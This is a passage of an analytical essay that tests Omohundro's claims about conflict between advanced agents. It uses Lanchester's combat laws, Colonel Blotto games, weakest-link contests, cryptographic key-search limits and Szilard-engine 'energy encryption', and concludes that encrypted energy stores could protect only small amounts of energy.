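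This resembles Omohundro's intermediate regime, although here a defender facing several times its own strength may destroy its attacker. But the result assumes that a stays the same as the region grows. Defenders spread over a larger volume are on average farther from their targets, so their fire may become less effective. If a falls by the same factor as b, the required number of attackers doesn't change. A defender that reveals its position by firing also exposes itself to aimed return fire. The square-root rule therefore applies to defenders that can strike across the whole region while staying hidden.

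Deitchman, writing about human wars, concluded that regular forces could win by choosing suitable weapons, tactics and group sizes, but that it would be extremely difficult to reduce the large numerical advantage they had needed in recent successful campaigns.

### The cost of splitting up

Spreading out can also be a serious mistake. Suppose both sides can aim, and the defender splits its y units into n equal groups that the attacker can find and fight one after another. Each group has a strength of a(y/n)², and the attacker's strength, bx², falls by that amount in each fight. To defeat every group, the attacker needs a total strength of n × a(y/n)², or ay²/n, which is only 1/n of the defender's strength before it split up. If both sides' units are equally effective, an attacker facing 100 groups needs only a tenth as many units as the defender.

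In a smaller example from MacKay, a force of 100 units, each three times as effective as an enemy unit, attacks 200 defenders. If the defenders stay together, they win, because 200² is greater than 3 × 100². If the attackers can fight the defenders one group of 100 at a time, they destroy both groups, with about 82 attackers surviving the first fight and about 58 the second. Lanchester calculated that a navy forced to keep its battle fleet in two equal, widely separated halves would need about 40 per cent more ships to be as strong as before.

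This calculation assumes that no group helps another and that the attacker can use its whole force against each group in turn. It also assumes aimed fire, because dividing a force does not weaken it under the linear law.

The outcome depends mostly on whether the attacker can find the scattered units. Suppose 100 defenders scatter as single units, with *a* still equal to 0.01. If the attackers know every position and can aim as well as the defenders, they need just over ten units to destroy them one at a time. If they know only that the defenders are somewhere in a million cubic kilometres, and the defenders can all still fire at them, they need more than 1,414. The embattled agent Omohundro described, which spreads out and makes itself hard to sense, needs to do both, because spreading out alone would make it weaker against an attacker that can aim.

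### How well the equations fit real fights

Historical battles give the square law little support. MacKay lists attempts to fit Lanchester's equations to Iwo Jima, the Ardennes and the tank battle of Kursk, and judges the fit "not to be so good". *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model* (2025) tests the square law's daily predictions of German strength at Kursk and American strength at Iwo Jima. At Kursk, the law did worse than guessing the average strength every day. It did better at Iwo Jima, where in one of three test scenarios it explained about as much of the variation as the paper's own model.

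Researchers have also estimated the exponents from battle data. Jerome Bracken proposed a general form in which a side's losses are proportional to the enemy's number raised to the power p, multiplied by its own number raised to the power q. Strength then grows as number to the power 1 + p − q. The square law has p = 1 and q = 0, while blind fire has p = q = 1. MacKay reports that Dean Hartley's analysis of a range of battles gave p = 0.45 and q = 0.75, so strength grew only as number to the power 0.7. Under that rule, the required multiple is k raised to the power 1/0.7 (about 1.43).

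| Effectiveness of a defending unit relative to an attacking one (k) | Required multiple, square law | Required multiple, linear law | Required multiple, Hartley's exponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 | 53 |
| 100 | 10 | 100 | 720 |

The last column is not a reliable forecast. Different battles and different ways of counting troops have produced very different exponents, and MacKay concludes that this kind of model is of little use for predicting a particular battle. Part of the problem is that suitable data are scarce. Lanchester's equations describe continuous slaughter in which everybody fights, and few people keep accurate daily records in those conditions. Good records are more likely to describe a series of small engagements.

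Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014), in *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, tested Lanchester's square law with data from several air campaigns and found that the fighting did not follow a tactical square law. They found instead a consistent asymmetry between attack and defence. Lanchester had expected aircraft to follow the law because they can attack a target from above and below as well as from all sides. The result is evidence against assuming that machines in open space will follow the law just because there is no terrain to hide behind.

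Fights between animals can be studied in controlled experiments. *Complex battlefields favor strong soldiers over large armies in social animal warfare* (Lymbery, Webber and Didham, 2023) describes simulated battles between strong and weak soldiers in a computer game, followed by staged fights between a fixed number of large Australian meat ants and varying numbers of small Argentine ants. In both, the few strong fighters did better on complex ground than in the open. This agrees with Lanchester's reasoning, since obstacles stop a large army from surrounding its enemies, but it doesn't show that an army's strength in the open grows as the square of its numbers.

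Not every experiment found an effect of terrain. *Testing the predictions of Lanchester's laws of combat*, a conference paper on fire ants, describes staged fights between colonies of equal total weight in open arenas and in tunnels. In colonies with many small workers, the type of arena made no significant difference to how many workers died. *An Experimental Test of Lanchester's Models of Combat in the Neotropical Termite* (2022) noted that nobody had yet thoroughly tested the models on social animals.

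Field studies support the weaker claim that larger groups tend to win. *Fighting force and experience combine to determine contest success* (Green, Thompson and Cant, 2022) analysed 19 years of fights between groups of wild banded mongooses. The number of males in a group and the age of its oldest male most strongly influenced its chance of winning. A review of quantitative studies in *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* also found that larger animal groups usually win. Vervet monkeys were an exception. Their larger groups were more spread out, and spread-out groups were less likely to win, probably because their members had trouble coordinating. Lanchester's equations leave out this disadvantage of dispersal, which would also apply to a machine whose parts exchange signals slowly.

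### Applying the laws to machines

The algebra holds for any fighters whose losses follow the assumed rates, including machines, but the evidence from humans and animals gives no reason to assume that machines' losses would. Some causes of the equations' poor fit to that evidence might disappear, since a machine need not panic or misreport its losses. However, the equations also assume that both sides fight to the end, and a rational agent that is losing will often retreat or offer terms.

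The assumption that nobody replaces losses is even less realistic for agents that can manufacture their own parts. If each hidden defender can build copies of itself at rate g, the defenders' equation becomes dy/dt = gy − bxy, and their number falls only while the number of attackers, x, is greater than g/b. If 100 defenders were hiding in ten million cubic kilometres, so that b is 10⁻⁷, and could not rebuild, about 4,500 attackers would be enough to defeat them. If each defender can build one replacement every thousand hours, the attackers need 10,000 units just to stop the hidden force from growing, however few defenders are left. This threshold rises in proportion to the volume searched, so it eventually exceeds Deitchman's. The defenders need raw material and free energy to keep rebuilding, and an attacker with its own factories can replace its losses too.

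None of the values of a, b and g used here comes from a real machine. One way to estimate such rates is to simulate individual encounters in detail. *Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation* (2026) simulates a battle between human forces 500 times, with chance deciding whether a unit detects, hits or kills an enemy, and fits Lanchester's loss rates to the results. The same could be done for two artificial agents, but somebody would first have to specify their sensors, weapons and armour, and the fitted rates would apply only to those designs.

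## Attacking a defender spread over many sites

Omohundro thought that a large enough attacker would win by assigning sufficient force to each small subsystem of the defender. Lanchester's equations don't show how large the attacker has to be, because they leave out the defender's option of secretly moving strength between subsystems. If the defender can do this, the attacker doesn't know how much force is sufficient at any one subsystem.

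In 1921, the French mathematician Émile Borel described a game of this kind that game theorists now call Colonel Blotto. Two sides each secretly divide a fixed force among n sites, then reveal their choices at the same moment. The larger force at each site takes it, and each side wants to take as many sites as possible.

### The force needed to take every site

Suppose a defender has X units of force to protect n sites, and the attacker takes any site where its force at least matches the defender's. An attacker with nX units can put X units at every site. The defender can't put more than X at any site, so the attacker takes all n sites whatever the defender does.

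Suppose a defender has X units of force and n sites to protect. An attacker with fewer than nX units must send fewer than X to at least one site. If the defender picks a site at random and sends its whole force there, it has at least a one in n chance of holding that site. The attacker can therefore be certain of taking every site only if it has at least n times the defender's force.

This supports Omohundro's claim that some multiple is always enough, but the multiple equals the number of sites, which the defender partly controls. The defender can't raise that number forever, because very small parts are useless to it. A 1,000-tonne agent whose smallest useful part weighs a tonne can have at most 1,000 sites.

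### Smaller advantages

The economist Brian Roberson published the solution for unequal forces in 2006. Suppose there are 1,000 sites, the attacker has 10,000 units and the defender has 1,000. The attacker's best plan is to send each site a random amount between 0 and 20 units, with every amount equally likely. The defender's best plan is to leave about 900 sites empty and send random amounts from the same range to the other 100. Each side is equally likely to have more units at each of those 100 sites, so the defender expects to hold 50 of them, or 5 per cent of the total.

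Neither side can do better by changing its plan. Against the attacker's plan, each unit the defender sends to a site adds one chance in 20 of holding it, up to 20 units, so 1,000 units hold 50 sites however the defender distributes them. Against the defender's plan, the attacker can take the 900 empty sites by sending even a tiny force to each. Each of its units also adds one chance in 200 of taking a further site, so its 10,000 units take 50 more. The hard part of the proof is showing that each side can choose random amounts that always add up to exactly its total force.

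In general, the weaker side expects to hold a share of the sites equal to half the ratio of its force to the stronger side's. The defender's plan requires sending up to twice the attacker's average to a single site, which the defender can't do if the attacker is too large. *Errata* (Roberson, 2010) shows that the rule holds when the weaker side's force is more than 2/n of the stronger side's, where n is the number of sites. With 1,000 sites, the rule covers every advantage below 500 to one. The correction also gives a formula for larger advantages. If the attacker has R times the defender's force, and R is from n/2 to n − 1, the defender expects to hold 2 − 2R/n sites.

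| Attacker's force relative to defender's | Sites the defender expects to hold, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 500 |
| 2 | 250 |
| 10 | 50 |
| 100 | 5 |
| 500 | 1 |
| 750 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0 |

How much more force an attacker needs therefore depends heavily on what counts as defeat. The attacker needs twice the defender's force to expect to win three quarters of the sites, ten times to expect to win 95 per cent, and a thousand times to be sure of winning them all.

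### What the game assumes

The high threshold depends on the defender moving its force unseen. If the attacker could see the defender's choices before making its own, it could match the defender at every site and would need no more force than the defender has. If the defender could see the attacker's choices first, the attacker's best option would be to put ten units at every site. The defender could then hold 99 sites, about twice as many as before, by putting slightly more than ten units at each.

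Agents would probably fall between these cases. An agent can send software at the speed of light, but its factories and radiators are much harder to move. *Colonel Blotto Games with Favoritism* (2021) studies games in which some forces are already at particular sites and one side's units may be more effective than the other's. It gives an algorithm that approximates the best random plans. The algorithm isn't needed in the simple case where each of the defender's units is worth three of the attacker's at every site, because the defender then in effect has three times as much force. In that case, an attacker with ten times the defender's force leaves it 15 per cent of the sites, and needs 3n times the defender's force to be certain of taking all n sites.

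Sites may also differ in value. If both sides value each site equally highly and send force in proportion to that value, the defender can expect to keep about the same share of the total value as it would keep of the sites if they were all worth the same. This fails when one site is too important. Suppose half of the defender's value lies in a single power plant. The attacker can be sure of taking it by sending 1,000 of its 10,000 units there, as many as the defender has in total.

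Another assumption is that unused force is worthless, so the attacker has no reason to save any. But an agent can save free energy and use it later. *The Non-Constant-Sum Colonel Blotto Game* (Roberson and Kvasov, 2010) solves a version in which unspent resources keep their value. Suppose there are ten sites, each worth as much as the defender's whole force, and the attacker has ten times that force. In the original game, the attacker would take all ten. By the paper's formulas, on average it commits only about 2.2 times the defender's force, and the defender keeps about 2.2 sites. To be sure of taking every site, the attacker would have to use force worth as much as the sites themselves, so it would gain nothing.

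### When lost sites stay lost

A defender that holds 5 per cent of its sites after one round may soon lose those too. Suppose both sides keep their forces and play again over the remaining sites, each trying to win as many as possible in every round. If the attacker has ten times the defender's force, a defender that starts with 1,000 sites keeps about 50 after the first round and two or three after the second. The attacker can then match or exceed the defender's whole force at every remaining site, so the defender loses them all in the third round.

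Extra sites delay this very little. A defender that starts with a million sites has about 50,000 after one round, then about 2,500, 125 and six after the next three, and loses those in the fifth. It has a thousand times as many sites as the first defender but lasts only two rounds longer.

The result is slightly worse for the defender if each side loses the force it had at the sites it failed to win. In the first round of the 1,000-site example, each side would lose about 333 units on average, which is a third of the defender's force but only about 3 per cent of the attacker's. Other penalties might fall mainly on the attacker. *Blotto Games with Costly Winnings* analyses a version in which winning reduces a player's chances of winning later, which should hurt the attacker more because it wins most of the sites.

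To survive indefinitely, the defender has to replace its losses. Against a tenfold attacker, it must multiply its surviving sites by 20 between rounds. Factories that doubled in number every hour, like the idealised copies of Drexler's machine, would take about four hours and twenty minutes to do this. The defender would also need raw material, energy and new locations that the attacker hasn't found. How long the intermediate regime lasts therefore depends less on the initial number of sites than on how quickly the defender can create new ones.

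### One survivor or every site

An agent may be able to achieve its goal as long as one of its sites survives. A chess robot that wants to win games, for example, can do so through any working copy of itself. Omohundro expected agents to protect themselves by making copies, or by building other agents that pursue the same goals. Another agent may have a thousand parts and need all of them to function. Economists call the first case a best-shot contest and the second a weakest-link contest, terms that Jack Hirshleifer introduced in 1983.

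An attacker with ten times the defender's force again faces 1,000 sites. If the defender needs to keep only one, it can send its whole force to a site chosen at random. The attacker can match that force at no more than ten sites, so the defender has at least a 99 per cent chance of surviving the round. But it may lose the other 999 sites, and unless the survivor can escape or make new copies, the attacker will know where to find it in the next round.

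If the defender must hold every site, an attacker with a tenth of the defender's force has the same advantage, because the defender can match the attacker's whole force at no more than ten sites. An attacker that strikes one site at random therefore succeeds at least 99 per cent of the time.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, reached a similar conclusion for players that choose how much effort to spend. In their model, the defender has to hold every front, while the attacker needs to win only one. When there are many fronts, the defender can expect no net gain from fighting, even if it has an advantage at each one. Sometimes it surrenders without making any effort.

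Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, solved both kinds of contest for cases in which the larger force always wins a site. Neither side has a fixed amount of force, so each weighs the force it uses against the value it puts on success. To measure the defender's relative strength, Kovenock and Roberson divide its valuation by the attacker's, then divide the result by n if the defender must hold all n sites or multiply it by n if the defender needs only one. The table applies their formulas to ten sites when both sides value success at 100 units of force.

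| | Defender must hold all ten | Defender needs only one |
|---|---|---|
| Defender's relative strength | 0.1 | 10 |
| Chance that the defender commits no force | 90% | 0% |
| Chance that the attacker doesn't attack | 0% | 90% |
| Chance that the defender succeeds | 5% | 95% |
| Defender's expected value after costs | 0 | 90 |
| Attacker's expected value after costs | 90 | 0 |

In the right-hand column, the defender guards one site at random with at most ten units. The attacker doesn't know which one, so it has to attack all ten sites, which usually takes too many resources to be worth trying. In the left-hand column, the attacker strikes one site at random and the defender has to guard all of them.

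Real agents would combine the two structures. An agent might need power, computing, manufacturing, cooling and sensing to survive, but have several installations for each. In Kovenock and Roberson's solution, a function with m interchangeable installations adds 1/m to the defending agent's exposure, and the agent's relative strength is inversely proportional to its total exposure. With five functions, the total is 5 if each has one installation and 0.5 if each has ten. If the agent has a hundred installations for four of the functions but only one for cooling, the total is 1.04, almost all of it from cooling, so adding installations for the other functions would hardly help. When both sides value success equally, the attacker attacks the cooling 96 per cent of the time.

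These results depend partly on the contest function, the formula that turns the forces at a site into each side's chance of winning it. Kovenock and Roberson assumed that the larger force always wins the site. Clark and Konrad set each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort there, so a small force sometimes wins by luck. In their model, the attacker does best by attacking every front at once, rather than one at random.

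*The attack and defense of weakest-link networks* reports laboratory experiments with both rules. When the larger force always won, attackers attacked one random target more than 80 per cent of the time, as the theory predicts. When luck affected the outcome, they still did so almost 45 per cent of the time and attacked every target less than 30 per cent of the time. The players were people, and a rational agent might follow the theory more closely.

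Luck matters much more to a defender that needs only one survivor. Suppose the attacker has ten times the defender's force at each of 1,000 sites, and the second rule applies to each site independently. The defender has a 1 in 11 chance of holding each site, so it expects to hold about 91, and its chance of losing all 1,000 is roughly 4 in 10⁴². Under this rule, no finite advantage makes the attacker certain to win. The estimate fails if the copies share a weakness, because an attacker that discovers it might disable them all.

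### When both sides grow

Doubling both sides' forces changes nothing in the Colonel Blotto game, because only their ratio and the number of sites matter. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that the absolute size of the forces also matters under more realistic assumptions. As both sides invest more, the balance can shift first towards the attacker and then towards the defender.

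Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion has a front with N points. To break through at a point, the attacker has to destroy the defenders there, and each defender is worth B attackers. At most M units of force can usefully fit at one point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its force evenly. The attacker concentrates as much force as it can at as many points as it can fill. The table uses their example of ten points and a two-to-one defensive advantage, and measures force in multiples of M.

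| Defender's force | Attackers that break through if both forces are equal | Attacker-to-defender ratio needed for one unit to break through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| 4.5 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 0 | No ratio is enough |

At first, larger forces help the attacker because it can send more units through thinly held points. Eventually the defender has enough force at every point to stop as many units as the attacker can fit into one. In this example that happens at five units, beyond which even an attacker a million times larger can't break through.

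This is a counterexample to the claim that a large enough multiple always suffices, but only within the model. Garfinkel and Dafoe modeled a single round of fighting. They suspected that more rounds would not usually change the basic pattern, but had not studied this in depth. An attacker that can send repeated waves and replace its losses might wear down a front that would stop any single assault. Omohundro's claim therefore needs the further assumption that the attacker can use its extra resources against the defender, either all at once or over time.

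The same pattern appears in their model of software vulnerabilities, which is relevant to agents that keep identical copies. Suppose the defender's software has ten flaws and each side finds some at random. The attacker can use any flaw that only it has found. If each side finds one flaw, the attacker expects to have 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, it expects 2.5, and if each finds all ten, it has none. The defender does better if the two sides tend to find the same flaws, and worse if its software keeps acquiring new ones.

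Growth eventually favours the defender only if it can cover every route of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubted that a ship could do this against missiles, because very densely packed interceptors would get in each other's way. If each interceptor stops its target nine times in ten and the ship launches one per missile, then on average one missile gets through from a salvo of ten, but 100 get through from a salvo of 1,000. They thought full coverage was more plausible for defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Dispersal makes full coverage harder, because an agent that adds sites as fast as it adds force does not increase the force at each site.

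## Hiding and encrypting matter and energy

A weak defender in the Colonel Blotto game depends on the attacker not knowing where its forces are. In the 2010 slides, Omohundro took this idea further and claimed that physical conflict between advanced agents becomes informational, meaning that the outcome depends mainly on what each side knows and can compute. He therefore proposed two defences: a body that takes too many resources to read, and a store of energy that only its owner can use.

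### Owning as knowing

In game-theoretic physics, where no court settles ownership, Omohundro counted an agent as owning atoms or free energy if it knows where they are and has equipment in place that can act on them. In this sense, an agent does not own a buried, charged battery if it has lost the record of the battery's location or has no machine that can reach it.

By this definition, a target that detects and catches a projectile becomes its owner, so Omohundro called such a projectile a gift. He inferred that an attack needs either hidden information or an exploitable weakness in the target's structure.

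However, a defender that knows about a projectile must also absorb its energy quickly. It could track a thousand projectiles arriving together and still be destroyed. The second half of Omohundro's definition is having equipment that can act, which still depends on matter and energy.

Knowledge also affects how much a victor gains. *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that a machine could in principle take an object apart while producing almost no heat, if it had an atomically accurate model of the object. A conqueror without such a model has to break bonds blindly, and much of the energy it hoped to capture turns into heat.

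### A body that is costly to read

In his 2009 slides, Omohundro advises an agent in conflict to make its shape hard for others to sense, store and predict, but easy for itself. For example, a kilogram of the agent could contain 10²⁵ atoms of two kinds, such as carbon and silicon, in an order that looks random.

To sense the order with X-rays that resolve single atoms, the attacker has to scatter at least one photon from each atom. At a wavelength of 0.1 nanometres, this takes 20 gigajoules, over 300 times the energy needed to separate a kilogram of diamond into atoms. The defender would absorb much of this energy, so reading the object would destroy it.

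Storing the order of the defender's atoms takes one bit per atom. If the attacker's memory also holds one bit per atom, a full record of the defender needs about as much matter as the defender itself. Each time the defender rearranges itself, the attacker has to overwrite the record, which at 300 K produces at least 29 kilojoules of heat per kilogram.

An attacker that could predict the defender's next rearrangement would not need to look again. The defender can prevent such prediction by choosing each rearrangement with a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short secret number, called a seed, into a long sequence that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. Even after watching a billion rearrangements, the attacker would then have no useful advantage in guessing the next one.

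The defender can work out where every atom should be from a 256-bit seed and the program, so it doesn't need a map. It still has to move the atoms, and moving them quickly wastes energy.

An attacker that only wants to destroy the defender can ignore nearly all this detail. It needs to find an object some metres across, and perhaps the coolant pipes inside, which it can do with light or radar using a tiny fraction of 20 gigajoules. The defence works best against an attacker that wants to capture the defender intact, copy it or predict its moves.

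If both sides hide and encrypt their matter and energy, each spends much of its effort trying to uncover what the other has hidden. *Creating a Cooperative Future* (Omohundro, 2009) calls this "Mutually Assured Distraction". The stronger agent can generate more complexity than the weaker one, so the defence helps the weaker agent only if hiding something takes far less effort than uncovering it.

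### Problems that are easier to pose than to solve

Omohundro based that difference in effort on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly. If the classes differ, solutions to some problems are much harder to find than to check. In the 2010 slides, the weaker agent poses a random problem and cooperates only if the stronger one solves it.

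P ≠ NP doesn't guarantee that this will work, because P ≠ NP is about the hardest cases of a problem, and a random case may be easy. For example, deciding whether a network can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked points match is among the hardest problems in NP. Yet in 1984 Herbert Wilf showed that a simple search can decide this for random networks in an average time that doesn't grow with the network's size, because it soon finds a small cluster of points that can't be coloured with three colours.

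A defender also needs to know the solution in order to open the lock. Cryptographers therefore rely on one-way functions. A function f is one-way if a computer can quickly compute f(x) from x, but no efficient program given f(x) for a random n-bit x has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that gives the same output. A chance is negligible if, for every positive whole number k, it stays below 1/nᵏ once n is large enough.

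One-way functions can exist only if P ≠ NP, because otherwise a computer could find an input that produces a given output about as easily as it could check one. Nobody knows whether P ≠ NP is enough to guarantee that they exist. In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described a possible world, Pessiland, where many random problems are hard but there are no one-way functions. Agents there could give one another hard problems, but they couldn't create hard problems together with their solutions, as a locksmith makes a lock together with its key. Impagliazzo and three colleagues proved in 1999 that if one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators.

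Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate for a one-way function. A computer can do it almost instantly, but nobody has published a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from their product. An agent with a large quantum computer could recover them using an algorithm that Peter Shor found in 1994. Other candidates have no known fast quantum attack, but nobody has proved that any of them is one-way.

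One method needs no conjecture. If the defender picks its arrangement truly at random, no amount of computing will reveal it. But the defender must then store a map as large as the attacker's, so it can no longer use the arrangement with few resources.

### Searching for a key

An attacker that finds no flaw in a cipher can still try every key. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷, possible values. Suppose the attacker's computer runs at 3 K, slightly warmer than empty space, and erases one bit for each key it tries. By Landauer's limit, the full search takes at least 3.3 × 10⁵⁴ joules. The Sun will radiate about 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules in its ten-billion-year lifetime, so the attacker would need the lifetime output of nearly 30 billion Suns.

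This figure doesn't prove that such a key is safe, although it is often cited as proof, because the attacker doesn't have to erase anything. It can test a key, note whether it worked, run the test backwards and move on to the next one. The search then has no minimum energy, but it still takes time. Lloyd estimated that a kilogram of ordinary matter could perform 10⁴⁰ operations a second. At that rate, a computer with the mass of the Earth could perform 2²⁵⁶ operations in about 61,000 years. Testing one key takes thousands of operations, so the search would last tens of millions of years or more, and 10¹⁵ times as long on a computer of Drexler's design.

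A reversible search also dissipates more energy the faster it runs. If M machines share N steps and finish in T seconds, each step lasts τ = MT/N seconds. If each step dissipates β/τ joules, as in Thumann and Soloveichik, the whole search dissipates βN²/(MT) joules. Adding one bit to the key doubles N, which quadruples the energy unless the attacker uses more machines or waits longer.

Quantum computing weakens the key much more. In 1996 Lov Grover found a quantum search that needs about 0.79 × 2ⁿᐟ² steps for an n-bit key, or 2.7 × 10³⁸ steps for 256 bits. If each step erased one bit at 3 K, perhaps to correct errors, the search would take 7.7 × 10¹⁵ joules, which a one-gigawatt power station produces in about three months. But the steps have to run one after another, so a hundred quantum computers would finish only ten times sooner than one.

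No quantum method can do much better without exploiting the cipher's structure. *Computational Work Extraction* (Arora, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) uses a theorem that limits the chance of inverting a random function on n-bit strings to (2q + 1)²/2ⁿ after q evaluations. With 256 bits and 10³⁰ evaluations, the chance is at most about 3 in 10¹⁷.

Doubling the key length therefore offsets the speedup from Grover's search, and requires only another 256 bits of memory and somewhat more computing from the defender. The energies in the table assume one erasure per step at 3 K.

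| Key length in bits | Steps, ordinary search | Energy in joules | Steps, Grover's search | Energy in joules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9.8 × 10¹⁵ | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 0.0004 |
| 256 | 1.2 × 10⁷⁷ | 3.3 × 10⁵⁴ | 2.7 × 10³⁸ | 7.7 × 10¹⁵ |
| 512 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵⁴ | 3.8 × 10¹³¹ | 9.1 × 10⁷⁶ | 2.6 × 10⁵⁴ |

The 2014 slides from Self-Aware Systems put the capacity of the visible universe at 10¹²² operations and conclude that even as a quantum computer it couldn't search all possible 500-bit keys. This is true of ordinary search, which takes about 10¹⁵⁰ steps, but not of Grover's quantum search, which takes only about 10⁷⁵. A key would need roughly 812 bits to put Grover's search beyond 10¹²² steps.

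The difficulty of searching for an encryption key is the best support so far for Omohundro's view that a weak agent can hold out against a much stronger one. An attacker with a million times the defender's computing power can find a key only 20 bits longer than the defender could in the same time, or 40 bits longer if it can run Grover's search a million times faster. An attacker would therefore need astronomically more computing power than the defender to win, but only if it can't win without the key.

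### Getting work from knowledge

Omohundro wanted to lock up energy in the same way. Whether this is possible depends on how knowledge relates to usable energy, a question that goes back to an 1867 thought experiment by James Clerk Maxwell. He imagined a tiny being, later called Maxwell's demon, at a door between two chambers of gas. The demon makes one chamber hot and the other cold by letting fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. An engine could run on the temperature difference, which seems to break the second law of thermodynamics.

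In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the puzzle to a single molecule in a box at temperature T. The demon slides a partition into the middle, observes which half the molecule is in, and lets the molecule push the partition across the empty half like a piston. Heat from the surroundings keeps the molecule moving at the same average speed. As the volume doubles, the molecule does kT ln 2 joules of work.

The demon now has one bit in its memory, recording left or right. To repeat the cycle forever with a finite memory, it has to erase that bit, and by Landauer's limit this takes at least the kT ln 2 of work it gained. Charles Bennett resolved the paradox this way in 1982. So a blank memory is a kind of fuel. *Complexity-constrained quantum thermodynamics* (Munson, Kothakonda and colleagues, 2024) uses a model with the same accounting, in which resetting an unknown bit requires one unit of work and letting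 a known bit become random yields one unit.

In 2014 Jonne Koski and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a Szilard engine that used the position of a single electron, extracting about kT ln 2 of work per bit.

### Energy encryption

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, suggested that a weak agent could scramble ordered energy, such as starlight, using a key that only it knows, an idea he called "energy encryption". If a stronger agent seized the energy, the weak agent would throw away the key and make the energy useless, so the stronger agent would do better to trade than to seize it.

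An owner could do this with a row of Szilard's boxes. The owner uses a 256-bit key to generate a long pseudorandom string of lefts and rights, then traps one molecule in each box on the side the string gives. To recover the energy, the owner generates the string again, puts each piston on the empty side and collects kT ln 2 per box. The owner then runs the generator backwards, so only the key is left to erase.

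An attacker without the key can look inside each box and collect the same work, but this fills its memory with an apparently random string. Erasing that string takes as much work as it collected, so its net gain is zero. Only the difficulty of computing the key protects the energy, so an attacker with unlimited computing power could work out the key from the first few hundred boxes and collect the work from the rest without looking inside.

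Two recent lines of theory make this difficulty precise. Munson and colleagues define how random a memory appears to an observer that can apply at most r logic gates. An initially blank memory scrambled by random gates looks almost fully ordered to this observer until the number of gates reaches about r. Munson and colleagues prove that it looks almost completely random after roughly r⁵ gates, and expect the true threshold to be close to r. This alone doesn't help a weak defender, which would have to apply more gates than its stronger enemy can. A key is better because the defender needs only a modest number of gates, and the attacker's difficulty is finding out which ones.

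Arora and colleagues study keys of this kind. They start from ergotropy, the most work that any reversible process can extract from an isolated quantum system, and allow only processes that an efficient program could design and run. Some systems have large ergotropy, yet no efficient process can extract more than a negligible amount of work from them.

A simplified version of these constructions uses 200 bits, of which only the last hundred can hold energy, one unit for each 1. The owner starts with random values in the first hundred and zeros in the rest, then uses a keyed cipher to shuffle the possible 200-bit strings. The result looks like 200 coin tosses, so the last hundred bits hold about 50 units of energy, which the owner has to supply. With the key, the owner can reverse the shuffle and get the energy back. Without the key, any efficient reversible process still leaves about 50 ones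 in the last hundred bits on average, so it extracts almost no energy.

Arora and colleagues prove this for large stores, assuming that some ciphers are secure against quantum computers. The owner also needs some blank memory to work in, which it returns blank. The result contradicts a conjecture in *Universal work extraction in quantum thermodynamics* (2025) that efficient observers can always tell a state with usable energy from one without it. The paper conjectured this because the usual way of disguising quantum states imitates completely random ones, which have almost no free energy on average. Arora and colleagues avoid this problem by scrambling ordinary bit strings.

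### How much energy a secret can protect

The theorems show that energy encryption is possible in principle, but it can protect only small amounts of energy. Free energy depends on E − TS, where E is the total energy, T is the temperature of the surroundings and S is the entropy. The owner and the attacker agree about E and T and differ only about S, because the attacker doesn't know the arrangement. Each hidden bit adds k ln 2 to the entropy as the attacker sees it, so it protects only kT ln 2 of energy. An attacker that can use the surroundings as a heat reservoir can in principle extract the rest of the free energy.

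A kilogram of matter with 10²⁵ atoms and one hidden bit per atom protects 29 kilojoules at 300 K, less than a perfect engine could extract from a litre of freshly boiled water. At 3 K it protects only 290 joules, so an attacker could tow the store into deep space and extract most of the energy that was protected at 300 K. Hiding one second of the Sun's output at 300 K would require nearly a fifth of the Moon's mass.

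According to a comment on a blog post about the 2007 talk, the cryptographer Ralph Merkle agreed that a key could protect some energy but objected that an attacker could still collect the hydrogen atoms and fuse them. Scrambling the atoms hardly matters because fusion doesn't depend on how they were arranged. Fusing a kilogram of hydrogen into helium releases about 6.4 × 10¹⁴ joules, while hiding one bit in each atom at 300 K would protect only 1.7 million joules, or about one part in 370 million.

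Building even a small store of encrypted energy would be difficult. Linksvayer's *Energy encryption* describes the idea as one that "seems impossible". In reply, Nick Hay proposed dividing hot and cold gas into cubes about a nanometre wide and shuffling them with a secret key. The cubes must be so small that measuring a cube's temperature would make it lukewarm. At ordinary pressure, however, a cubic nanometre of gas contains a molecule only about a fortieth of the time. A dense material would fill the cubes, but heat crosses a nanometre of plastic in around ten picoseconds, so the hot and cold cubes would all become lukewarm almost immediately. Larger cubes would stay hot for longer, but an attacker could measure them. A bit that doesn't leak, such as the position of a trapped particle, is a better choice.

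Scrambling and unscrambling also use energy. If a cipher takes a hundred steps per bit in each direction, each step has to waste less than 1/200 of Landauer's minimum, or the owner loses more energy than the cipher protects. Conventional computers waste far more than the minimum. Another commenter on the post first thought ciphers couldn't run reversibly, then worked out that they can, but nobody there estimated how much energy that would take.

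Linksvayer later found engineering research that uses "energy encryption" in a different sense, for wireless chargers that vary their frequency chaotically so that only a receiver with the right key can stay tuned and draw power. This protects energy only in transit, and anyone who seized the charger could still use its supply. No one appears to have built a working store of the kind Omohundro described.

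### Captured keys and burnt stores

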